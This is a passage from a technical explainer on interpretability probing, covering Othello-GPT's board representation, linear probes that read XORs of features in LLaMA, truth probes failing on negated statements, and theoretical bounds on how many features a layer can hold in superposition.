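| Linear | Trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Linear | Random | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| MLP | Trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| MLP | Random | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |

The linear probe did only a little better on the trained network than on the random one. The MLP probe misclassified 1.7% of squares at layer 7 of the trained network, but about a quarter of them in the random network. This makes it unlikely that the MLP itself was computing the board from traces of the moves, since a random network preserves some of those traces too.

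To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited its hidden states. They ran gradient descent on the hidden state, with the MLP probe fixed, until the probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different disc. They did this at every layer from the fourth to the last, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game can reach. Li and colleagues concluded that the network uses its representation of the board, and that this representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

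### Probing for "mine" and "yours"

One neuron's behaviour suggested labelling pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron in layer 5 that responded on odd-numbered moves, when black is to play, if square D1 was white and E2 was black. On even-numbered moves it responded to the opposite colours. In both cases, D1 belongs to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. The neuron's weights also indicated a third condition, that C0 is empty (Nanda numbers the columns from zero). The three squares lie on a diagonal, so these conditions make C0 a legal move for the current player.

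Nanda then trained one linear probe on odd-numbered moves and another on even-numbered moves. Both identified the colours almost perfectly, and their weight vectors were nearly the negatives of each other. Reversing the output of either probe made it work fairly well on the other player's moves, though less well in the corners.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whose turn it was instead of by colour. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was 99.0% accurate at the hidden state they call x⁴ and 99.6% at x⁶. With colour labels, a linear probe stayed near 75% at every layer after the embedding, and an MLP probe peaked at 98.7%.

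The "mine" and "yours" figures probably come from one layer later than the colour figures listed beside them. The paper lists 90.9% accuracy for "mine" and "yours" at x⁰, which it defines as the embedding. The embedding can contain little more than the latest move and its place in the sequence, which is too little information for such high accuracy. A shift of one layer would not change the comparison between the two kinds of label.

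The new directions also made editing simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden state at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. Some of the network's attention units, called heads, attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which also fits the new labels.

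### Colour is ownership times turn

Three numbers are enough to explain both sets of results. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. For a given square, let o be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move, −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and 0 if the square is empty. Let c be +1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square. Then

c = t·o

| To move | t | Owner | o | t·o | Colour |
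|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | Mine | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | 1 | Yours | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | −1 | Mine | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | −1 | Yours | −1 | 1 | Black |

For occupied squares, this is the four-point XOR problem again, with turn and ownership as the two coordinates. Suppose that the hidden state h stores both of them linearly, so that o = u·h + p and t = v·h + q for some vectors u and v and constants p and q. Multiplying the two gives

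c = (u·h)(v·h) + q(u·h) + p(v·h) + pq

Ownership is therefore a degree-one label and colour is a degree-two label on the same hidden state. The quadratic part is a single product of two linear scores, so a probe of this form needs only 1,026 coefficients per square, whereas a full quadratic probe on 512 dimensions has 131,841. Neither Li and colleagues nor Nanda and colleagues fitted a quadratic probe, but according to the formula, one should succeed.

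An MLP can compute the same product with two hidden units, because t·o = ReLU(t + o) + ReLU(−t − o) − 1 for all the values t and o can take here. Nanda guessed that the MLP probe had learned something like this, computing a square's colour from two features that the network stores separately, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour".

A linear probe for colour cannot use the ownership direction u, because a positive weight on u gives the right answer when black is to move and the wrong answer when white is to move, so the two effects cancel over a whole game. The probe can still detect empty squares, which are labelled the same way by colour and by ownership. On average over a game, about 46% of squares are empty. If the probe gets all of these right, an overall accuracy of 75% means it gets only about 54% of the discs right, which is close to chance. The 79.6% accuracy that Li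 and colleagues reported would mean about 62% of the discs.

The formula also explains why edits based on the "wrong" label worked. The gradient of c with respect to h is t·u + o·v. Making a disc "more black" therefore pushes the hidden state along u, towards "mine", when black is to move (t = 1), and along −u, towards "yours", when white is to move. If the MLP probe approximates the product, the gradient method was already moving hidden states along the direction that Nanda and colleagues later added by hand. The gradient's other term, o·v, moves the hidden state along the turn direction, v.

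Since t² = 1, the formula can be reversed to give o = t·c. If a network stored colour and turn linearly, a probe for ownership would therefore need to be quadratic. The degree a probe needs depends on both the label and the hidden state, so the results for the two labels together are evidence about which one Othello-GPT stores.

### How much of the board needs no flips

Even the 75% from the linear colour probe could suggest that the network partly tracks colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by measuring how much of the board one can predict without working out any flips. Garg gave simple classifiers the move number and, for each square, whether anyone had played there and, if so, who and how long ago. These inputs describe the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Garg did not give the classifiers the network's hidden states.

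| Label | Best classifier without flips | Linear probe on hidden state | Gain from adding the hidden state to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 74.5% | −0.1 points |
| Ownership | 81% | 98.6% | 18.0 points |

The last column compares linear probes with and without the hidden state. For colour, adding the hidden state to the record of who had played where did not improve accuracy. The linear colour probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network tracks flips, though the comparison does not show which cues the probe used. For ownership, adding the hidden state removed most of the error that remained with the record alone.

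Garg's results also show that, with limited data, a probe is less accurate when it has to do the multiplication itself. With about 4,700 training positions per square, the best nonlinear probe for colour reached 89%, while the linear probe for ownership reached 98.6% on the same positions. Li and colleagues obtained 98% for colour with more data.

### Choosing the label after seeing the result

When a linear probe fails, the network may still store a closely related feature linearly. Black and white are the obvious labels to a person, and Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Ownership is more useful for a network that has to find legal moves for both players, because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both sides when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". One neuron can therefore check a line of squares on every turn.

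But a researcher who is free to change the label can always find one that a linear probe reads. For any weight vector w, a linear probe can perfectly read the property "w·h is positive", whatever the network does. The risk is milder with sensible-looking labels, but a researcher can still multiply the original label by the turn, the move number's remainder or some other quantity until a probe succeeds, and report only the success. If such successes counted as evidence, the linear representation hypothesis would be impossible to refute. In their survey, Lee and colleagues use Othello-GPT to illustrate how much the conclusion depends on the choice of feature.

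Nanda and colleagues raise the problem themselves with an example from physics. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two bodies, and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between them. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law, linearly. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

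Ownership is much better supported than an arbitrary relabelling would be. Anyone can compute the label from the rules of the game without looking at a hidden state, and the same definition works for all 64 squares. Nanda also found it by studying a neuron inside the network, instead of trying labels until a probe worked. The edits are weaker evidence for ownership in particular, because edits based on the colour probe changed the moves almost as reliably. They still favour ownership in one respect, because the ownership edits needed only a fixed direction rather than a new gradient for each position.

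Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the MLP probe was computing colour from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, expected a nonlinear one. Olah was right, but his prediction, as Nanda describes it, did not name the feature. If the ownership label had failed, someone could have proposed another. The test would have been harder if the prediction had named the label, the layer and the expected accuracy before anyone trained the probe.

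### Later evidence for and against the linear account

Other studies have also found a linear representation of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) edited one layer at a time and found that this representation affects the predicted moves at certain layers around the middle of the network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that they all learn the layout of the board.

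*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second copy of the board in the original network. A linear probe for each square was 99.4% accurate after layer 5. The researchers then removed the directions it used from the hidden states and trained a new probe, which was only 33% accurate. They interpret this as chance and conclude that the network has no other linear representation of the board. The figure is oddly low, because always answering "empty" should be right for almost half the squares. It may be an average over the three classes, or the new probe may have trained badly. The test also could not detect a copy that only a nonlinear probe can read.

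A separate direction for each square and each state may still be an incomplete description. The usual linear probe has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from shared parts instead. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), and gives each combination the score

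rᵀB(h)f

where B(h) is a matrix whose entries are linear functions of the hidden state. Once r and f are fixed, the score is still linear in h, so this is a linear probe whose directions have to share their components. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. Compressing the ordinary probe to a similar size by a standard low-rank method reduced its accuracy to 85%, so the shared structure is more specific than low rank alone.

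The square vectors also reflect the geometry of the board, which was never part of the network's input. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than in two control experiments. Edits based on the shared parts changed the predicted moves as intended. The paper shows that the directions can be factored in this way, but it does not claim that the network itself keeps separate representations of squares and ownership, and it leaves open how the factors relate to the network's computation.

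The board does not account for all of the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which a linear probe could read the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the network's provisional predictions were all legal. From about move 30, the predictions often became legal at an earlier layer than the board became readable. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough to find a legal move. Editing the network's internal board still worked in this part of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use the board alongside some other method.

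Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, argue that reading individual boards does not establish that a network follows the rules connecting one board to the next. Their linear probes on Othello-GPT could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, but they did not test whether changing the directions the probes found changes the network's moves. They also cite earlier work by Vafa and colleagues, in which a version trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. The board was also harder to read from the championship version in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the best MLP probe misread 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the version trained on random games.

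## Linear probes that read XORs of unrelated features

In Othello-GPT, a linear probe could not read a disc's colour, which is the product of two features that the network appears to store linearly. In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks found that linear probes on a language model could read such products, or XORs, even of unrelated features. This weakens one of the main reasons for preferring linear probes, the hope that a probe too simple to compute a feature itself will find only features that matter to the network.

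### An attempt to refute the claim

The experiments grew out of a discussion of contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a model's representation of truth without labels. The method takes two versions of a text, such as one ending in "true" and one ending in "false", and fits a probe that gives them opposite answers. To stop the probe from reading the ending, it first subtracts the average hidden state for each ending. Researchers at Google DeepMind added an irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", to each text, and the resulting probe read the XOR of that word and the ending. This XOR also gives the two versions opposite answers, and subtracting the averages does not remove it.

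A linear probe can find an XOR only if the hidden state already makes it linearly readable. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that a language model that linearly represents features a and b will often linearly represent a XOR b too. This could be useful to the model because a weighted sum of a, b, their XOR and a constant can produce any Boolean function of a and b. Shah did not claim this holds for every pair of features. Marks thought even the general pattern was very implausible and ran experiments to prove Shah wrong.

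Marks used roughly 1,500 statements about which country a city is in, each paired with its negation ("The city of Paris is not in France"). Half of the pairs got the prefix "Alice:" and the other half "Bob:". Marks then trained linear probes on the layer 14 hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop, using 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. Marks trained one probe to detect whether the text began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. There is no obvious reason for a language model to represent this combination.

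If the hidden state stored only the two features themselves, a linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Marks's probes were perfect or nearly perfect on the held-out statements, and the result survived several changes to the experiment:

- Marks subtracted the average hidden state of the negated statements from each of them, and did the same for the affirmative ones. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still read the XOR of "not" and "Alice:".
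- Moving the names to the end of the statements made no difference.
- Marks also replaced the statements with text generated by a LLaMA model, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Linear probes could read the XOR of the two added words.

Marks concluded that Shah had been right. Other results suggest the pattern is common but not universal. Another researcher tried the same prefixes on 100,000 Amazon reviews with a different model. Linear probes detected the name and the review's sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but reached at most 75% on their XOR, which a probe could reach even if the model didn't linearly represent the XOR. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, a probe beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. Othello-GPT is probably another exception.

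### One nonlinear unit is enough

Code a and b as 0 or 1. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, point out that a single ReLU unit can compute their AND, as ReLU(a + b − 1). Since XOR is the sum of the two features minus twice their AND,

a XOR b = a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

| a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
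| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the hidden state it receives, so a and b usually remain readable in the next layer. If the layer also writes the output of this unit along a new direction, a linear probe can read the XOR with weights of 1 on a, 1 on b and −2 on the unit's output. Reading the XOR from the hidden state before the layer would require a quadratic probe (a + b − 2ab) or an MLP probe.

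More generally, suppose a layer turns h into h + V·ReLU(Uh + c), where U, V and c are the network's own weights. A linear probe on the result has the score

w·h + w·V·ReLU(Uh + c) + k

As a function of h, this is an MLP probe with an added linear term, and its hidden-layer weights come from the trained network. A linear probe at layer 14 therefore includes all the nonlinear computation of the layers before it. Keeping the probe linear limits only what it adds to that computation.

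A network could easily contain a useful unit of this kind. If a is "the first name is Michael" and b is "the last name is Jordan", their AND identifies a famous person, and storing it also makes the XOR readable. "Alice:" and "not" have no such natural combination. Marks tentatively favoured the explanation that the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the AND of the two, and that the probe adds up these weak signals. Another proposal is that the model's representation of feature a changes slightly when b is present, because the two compete for the same attention heads. If this change is consistent, a probe could use it to read the XOR.

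### XORs in networks with random weights

Even an untrained layer can make such combinations readable. Hänni and colleagues considered a ReLU layer with random, normally distributed weights. Its inputs are many features coded 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 at a time. They proved that if the layer is wide enough, a weighted sum of its outputs almost certainly gives the AND of any chosen pair of features to within a small error ε. The required width grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many units.

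The weighted sum compares two groups of units: those whose weights from a and b have the same sign, and those whose weights have opposite signs. If a and b are both on, their effects reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. The table gives the average output of each group when no other feature is on, in multiples of the weights' standard deviation:

| Features on | Same-sign units | Opposite-sign units | Difference |
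|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND, and combining that with a and b gives the XOR. Other active features add noise, which averages out over many units.

Trained layers can work in much the same way. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 units to make the ANDs of all pairs of 100 inputs linearly readable, with three inputs on at a time. Every unit contributed to every AND. When Newgas fixed the layer at random weights and trained only the readout, the pattern of readout weights was similar. The same units also make XORs readable, although the layer was not trained to do this.

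However, chance alone does not seem to explain the result on LLaMA. Marks shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the distribution of its weights. Linear probes could still detect "Alice:" and "not", but they could not beat the 75% baseline on the XOR. Another researcher passed random vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers. Linear probes could read XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that only a few features are active at once, and every entry of these vectors is always active. Copying reduces the number of independent features that interfere with one another. LLaMA's training may have produced similar redundancy, or useful features that happen to reveal the XOR.

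Marks tested only whether probes could read the XORs and did not intervene to see whether LLaMA uses them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain Marks's findings. They warn that a linear probe may detect concepts the network never uses, and that even a direction that explains 80% of the variance may not be strong evidence of use. Using only linear probes therefore does not guarantee that the network uses the features they detect.

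### Why a readable XOR could mislead a probe

Marks's main worry was that XORs could make probes fail on new kinds of input. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a, and b is 0 in all the training examples. On those examples, a XOR b is identical to a, so training cannot distinguish the two. When b is 1, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so a probe that had learned only the XOR would get every answer wrong.

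In practice, training would produce a mixture of the two directions. To see the effect, code both features as +1 or −1 and use their product ab in place of the XOR, which differs only in sign. Suppose the hidden state contains

h = α·a·u + β·ab·v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, and α and β are the strengths of the two signals. If b is always +1 in training, the hidden states lie at αu + βv and its negative, and the direction that separates them best is αu + βv. The probe's score on any input is then

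(αu + βv)·h = a(α² + β²b)

When b changes to −1, the score changes from a(α² + β²) to a(α² − β²). The outcome depends on which signal is stronger:

| β relative to α | Score when b = −1, relative to training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Correct |
| Half | 0.6 | Correct, with a smaller margin |
| Equal | 0 | Chance |
| Double | −0.6 | Reversed |

Shah replied to Marks that basic features are probably more salient than XORs, meaning that hidden states vary more along their directions. In this model, even a small advantage keeps the answers correct, though with noisy hidden states a smaller margin would mean more mistakes. Marks's data gave this some support. The direction for "not" roughly matched the largest source of variation in the hidden states, and the direction for "Alice:" roughly matched the third largest, but the XOR of the two appeared only from about the sixth largest onwards.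 A truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements also worked well on "Bob:" statements.

Newgas proposes a related reason why probes often generalise. In a simplified version of the trained layer, reading a basic feature takes weights no larger than 4, while reading an XOR takes weights of up to 13.3. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, which favours the basic feature, though Newgas notes that some penalties can favour the XOR instead.

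Salience matters more if a model also represents XORs of three or more features. N features have 2ᴺ − 1 XORs, counting each feature alone, and a researcher could not vary them all in the training data. But for large N, no layer could make all of them linearly readable. If the features can occur in any combination, a theorem by Forster on the sign patterns of matrices implies that a layer would need about 2^(N/2) dimensions to do so. LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions would be too few for 25 features. Shah expected XORs of many features to be rare in any case, because they are less useful to the model and less likely to arise by accident.

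### Truth probes and the word "not"

Marks's truth probes did much worse when they moved from affirmative to negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with almost the same formula as the one above. They approximated the hidden state of a statement as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G carries truth, and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P carries the product of truth and polarity. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two.

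Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions to layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements, and tested them on a held-out topic. The general direction was accurate on both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative statements but wrong on nearly all negated ones. They then built a classifier that separates the two directions. It was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting lies the model told in more realistic scenarios that were absent from the classifier's training data. Varying the second feature in training therefore solved the problem in this case.

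The relative strength of the two directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, so they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction became the stronger one, and probes trained the same way worked well on negated statements. The formula predicts this progression from reversed answers to chance to correct answers as α grows relative to β.

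But truth and polarity are related, unlike "Alice:" and "not". The product τp is +1 whenever the claim would be true without the word "not". For "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false and negated, it is +1 because Paris is in France. A model could plausibly first work out whether the city and country match, then combine that with "not" to determine whether the statement is true. In that case, the match would be the basic feature and truth would be the XOR. Poulis and colleagues interpret the early direction more loosely, as a surface feature such as polarity, but they also conclude that the model has not yet computed truth in those layers. The best-documented failure of the kind Marks predicted therefore involves an XOR that is useful for determining truth, so it is weak evidence that accidental XORs cause such failures.

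MLP probes can also have this problem. Bürger and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann found the same failure on negated statements in an MLP probe trained by Azaria and Mitchell. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, which fits the changes that Poulis and colleagues found between layers.

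*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that linear truth probes generalised well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer formats. XORs of truth with format could produce this pattern, but so could a truth signal that is weaker or stored differently in long conversations. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by training a second probe on the long conversations and comparing its direction with that of the first.

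## How many features a layer can hold if each is read linearly

The main remaining reason to start with linear probes is the architectural argument that Kriegeskorte and Douglas made about brains. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes much the same argument about artificial networks, whose layers begin by taking weighted sums. If a network stores a feature as a direction, a single neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step, which it could not do if the feature were stored nonlinearly. Features stored as directions are therefore easier for the next layer to read, but this does not show that networks must store features this way or that a layer has room to store all of them this way.

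### What a linear output layer requires

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, try to turn convenience into necessity. They make four assumptions about transformers, the architecture behind most language models:

1. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it.
2. Two parts of the network act on the hidden state as linear maps: the part of an attention head that copies information from one token to another, and the unembedding, the final matrix that produces a score for every possible next token.
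3. The same weights apply at every position in the text.
4. The token scores come straight from the unembedding, with no nonlinear step after it.

Their theorem shows that the hidden state carries a "communicable" feature in a subspace that is the same in all contexts. A feature is communicable if it has the same value in at least two contexts and a weighted sum of the outputs of one of these linear maps gives its value in every context. For a yes-or-no feature, the subspace is a single direction. The direction for France, for example, would be the same whether the text mentions Paris or Marseille.

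The proof follows almost directly from the definition. If W is the linear map and φ holds the weights of the sum, the feature's value is φᵀWh, which equals w·h with w = Wᵀφ. If two contexts have the same value, their vectors h can therefore differ only at right angles to w. Since w is already a perfect linear probe, the theorem shows that linearly readable features have a fixed direction, but not whether the features a network uses are linearly readable. Saurez and colleagues note that features which control where a head attends may be an exception, because that step is nonlinear.

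One of their experiments is more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The network reached about 95% accuracy on validation examples, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. From some other random starting points, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. A nonlinear output layer therefore lets a network represent its answer in a form that a linear probe cannot read. An ordinary language model's output layer is linear, so its last hidden states must represent the answer in a form that a linear layer can read. This constraint is weaker for the middle layers, which feed into nonlinear steps as well as linear ones.

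Saurez and colleagues also used the hidden state of a word such as "France" as a ready-made probe for phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, these probes correctly classified 84% of animal descriptions into six groups and 83% of country descriptions into five, but only 54% of phrases from cartoon characters into six. These are the scores of the best attention head for each task.

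### More features than neurons

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A network that gave every feature its own perpendicular direction could store only 4,096 features in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which seems too few for everything a language model has to track. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap. This can work because most features are absent from most inputs. For example, few sentences are about tennis, and even fewer are about both tennis and algebraic geometry. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and rebuild such sparse features. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions, arranging the features' directions in shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

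In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension:

h = f₁ − f₂

Each of the two features is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. ReLU(h) gives f₁ and ReLU(−h) gives f₂, and both are right unless the features occur together and cancel. If p is 1%, these estimates explain about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear estimate explains 50%, however rare the features are, because any linear function of h that rises with f₁ falls with f₂.

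Sometimes no decoder can recover which features were present. For example, a layer might represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A ReLU decoder can read any one of them perfectly when it is the only one present. But the three directions sum to zero, so an input with all three features produces the same hidden state as an input with none.

Shi and colleagues found no study that took a stated list of features and showed that more of them could be read from a layer of a trained language model than the layer has dimensions. They list as an open question whether superposition describes trained models or is only a useful way to think about them.

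### Storing linearly and reading linearly

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that researchers had often treated as one. Let z₁, …, z_m be the values of m features on some input. *Linear representation* means that the hidden state is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per feature:

h = z₁r₁ + z₂r₂ + … + z_m r_m

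*Linear accessibility* means that every feature also has a probe vector wᵢ whose dot product with the hidden state gives the feature's value to within a small error ε:

|wᵢ·h − zᵢ| < ε

The terminology varies between papers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) follows Hänni and colleagues in calling features "linearly represented" when a dot product can recover each of them. Garg and colleagues call this accessibility.

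A feature's probe vector can differ from the vector that represents it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. Numbers make the point concrete:

| Feature | Representation vector r | Probe vector w |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Happy | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The cat probe gives 1 on the cat vector and 0 on the happy vector, and the happy probe does the reverse. Both probes are perfect, even though the two representation vectors are only 45 degrees apart, because each probe is perpendicular to the *other* feature's representation vector.

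A researcher who steers a network with an accurate probe's weights may disturb other features. Adding the cat feature's representation vector to a hidden state raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged, but adding the cat probe's weight vector raises the cat reading by 2 and lowers the happy reading by 1. Garg and colleagues prove that in some cases every feature's probe vector is almost perpendicular to its representation vector. However, if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the error is small, each feature's probe vector must be nearly the same as its representation vector.

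### The number of dimensions needed

Suppose at most k of the m features are active on any one input. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs to represent all the features linearly and let a decoder recover their values on every such input.

If the decoder may be nonlinear, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a signal with few nonzero entries from few measurements. The decoder finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed hidden state. This requires all m representation vectors and solving an optimisation problem for each input, so the decoder is far more powerful than a typical MLP probe trained on labels for one property.

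If the decoder must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that about k²·log m dimensions are enough and that at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. For a million features with 20 active at once, the formulas give these values, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors:

| Decoder | Formula | k = 20, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, enough | k·log(m/k) | 216 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) | 1,445 |
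| Linear, enough | k²·log m | 5,526 |

The missing constants can be large, so these are not estimates for a real model. The formulas are more useful for showing what increases the required width most. Doubling the total number of features to two million raises the last figure by only 5%, but doubling the number of active features to 40 quadruples it and nearly doubles the nonlinear figure. The number of features that linear probes can read from a layer can therefore grow exponentially with its width, provided that few are active at once.

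The next layer still cannot read all the features because, as Garg and colleagues point out, each neuron takes only one weighted sum. A layer with 16,000 neurons can take at most 16,000 of the million possible readings.

### Why the active features count twice

The quadratic cost comes from interference between features. When probe i reads the hidden state, it gets

wᵢ·h = zᵢ(wᵢ·rᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(wᵢ·rⱼ) over the other active features j

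The first term is the signal if wᵢ·rᵢ is close to 1. Every other active feature adds an error in proportion to its overlap wᵢ·rⱼ. Keeping each overlap below ε/k is enough to keep the total error below ε, even in the worst case, where all the errors have the same sign.

Random directions achieve this in a wide enough layer. Garg and colleagues use the same random vector, with entries of ±1/√d, to represent a feature and to read it. Two such vectors typically overlap by about 1/√d. Keeping every overlap among m vectors below μ requires d to be about (log m)/μ². Setting μ = ε/k gives a width of about k²(log m)/ε².

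Choosing the vectors more cleverly cannot reduce d by much. The m × m matrix of overlaps wᵢ·rⱼ has rank at most d and diagonal entries close to 1. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that if d is too small, such a matrix must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every large group of features and find that each group contains a pair with an overlap larger than ε/k in magnitude. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that at least one probe has overlaps this large with 2k features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. An input with exactly those k features active shifts the probe's reading by more than ε, so d cannot be that small.

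### Adding a bias and an activation function

A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. For features that are either on or off, Garg and colleagues prove that a probe of the form ReLU(w·h + b) needs at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, just like a linear probe.

Applying ReLU to a linear probe's weighted sum improves the estimate of a feature's value but doesn't improve classification, because ReLU never reverses the order of two inputs. If the probe's output is higher for one input than for another, its weighted sum is higher too, so a threshold on the weighted sum can separate the same inputs. In the example with h = f₁ − f₂, where ReLU seemed to help so much, a linear probe that classifies f₁ as on whenever h is above 0.5 makes exactly the same mistakes as the ReLU decoder.

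Shi and colleagues say it is unresolved how many dimensions a linear map followed by an activation function needs. Garg and colleagues answer this question, up to logarithmic factors, for on-or-off features and activation functions that never decrease. Their result does not cover features with graded values, or functions such as squaring, which can reverse the order of two inputs. It also does not cover an MLP probe, which combines the outputs of several hidden units.

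### Typical inputs need fewer dimensions

The k² bounds guarantee a correct reading on every allowed input. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (September 2026), Vompa studies inputs whose active features have no special relation to the probe.

Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap between two directions is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. If someone deliberately activates the 20 features that overlap most with the probe for an absent feature, those overlaps average about 0.07, and the probe reads about 1.35 when the right answer is 0. With an arbitrary set of 20 active features, about half of the overlaps are positive and half are negative, so they largely cancel and the error is typically about 0.07. Errors that cancel in this way grow with √k, where k is the number of active features. Keeping the error below ε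 therefore only requires each overlap to be below roughly ε/√k, and the number of dimensions needed grows with k instead of k².

Vompa proves that, for random feature directions and a fixed set of k active features, linear decoding without noise succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

This formula includes its constants, as does one in Garg and colleagues' proof for the worst case, (2k²/ε²)·(2 ln m − ln δ). With k = 20, a million features, an error below 0.5 (enough to tell on from off) and δ = 1%, they give:

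| Guarantee | Dimensions that are enough |
|---|---|
| For one fixed set of active features | about 3,100 |
| For every set at once | about 103,000 |

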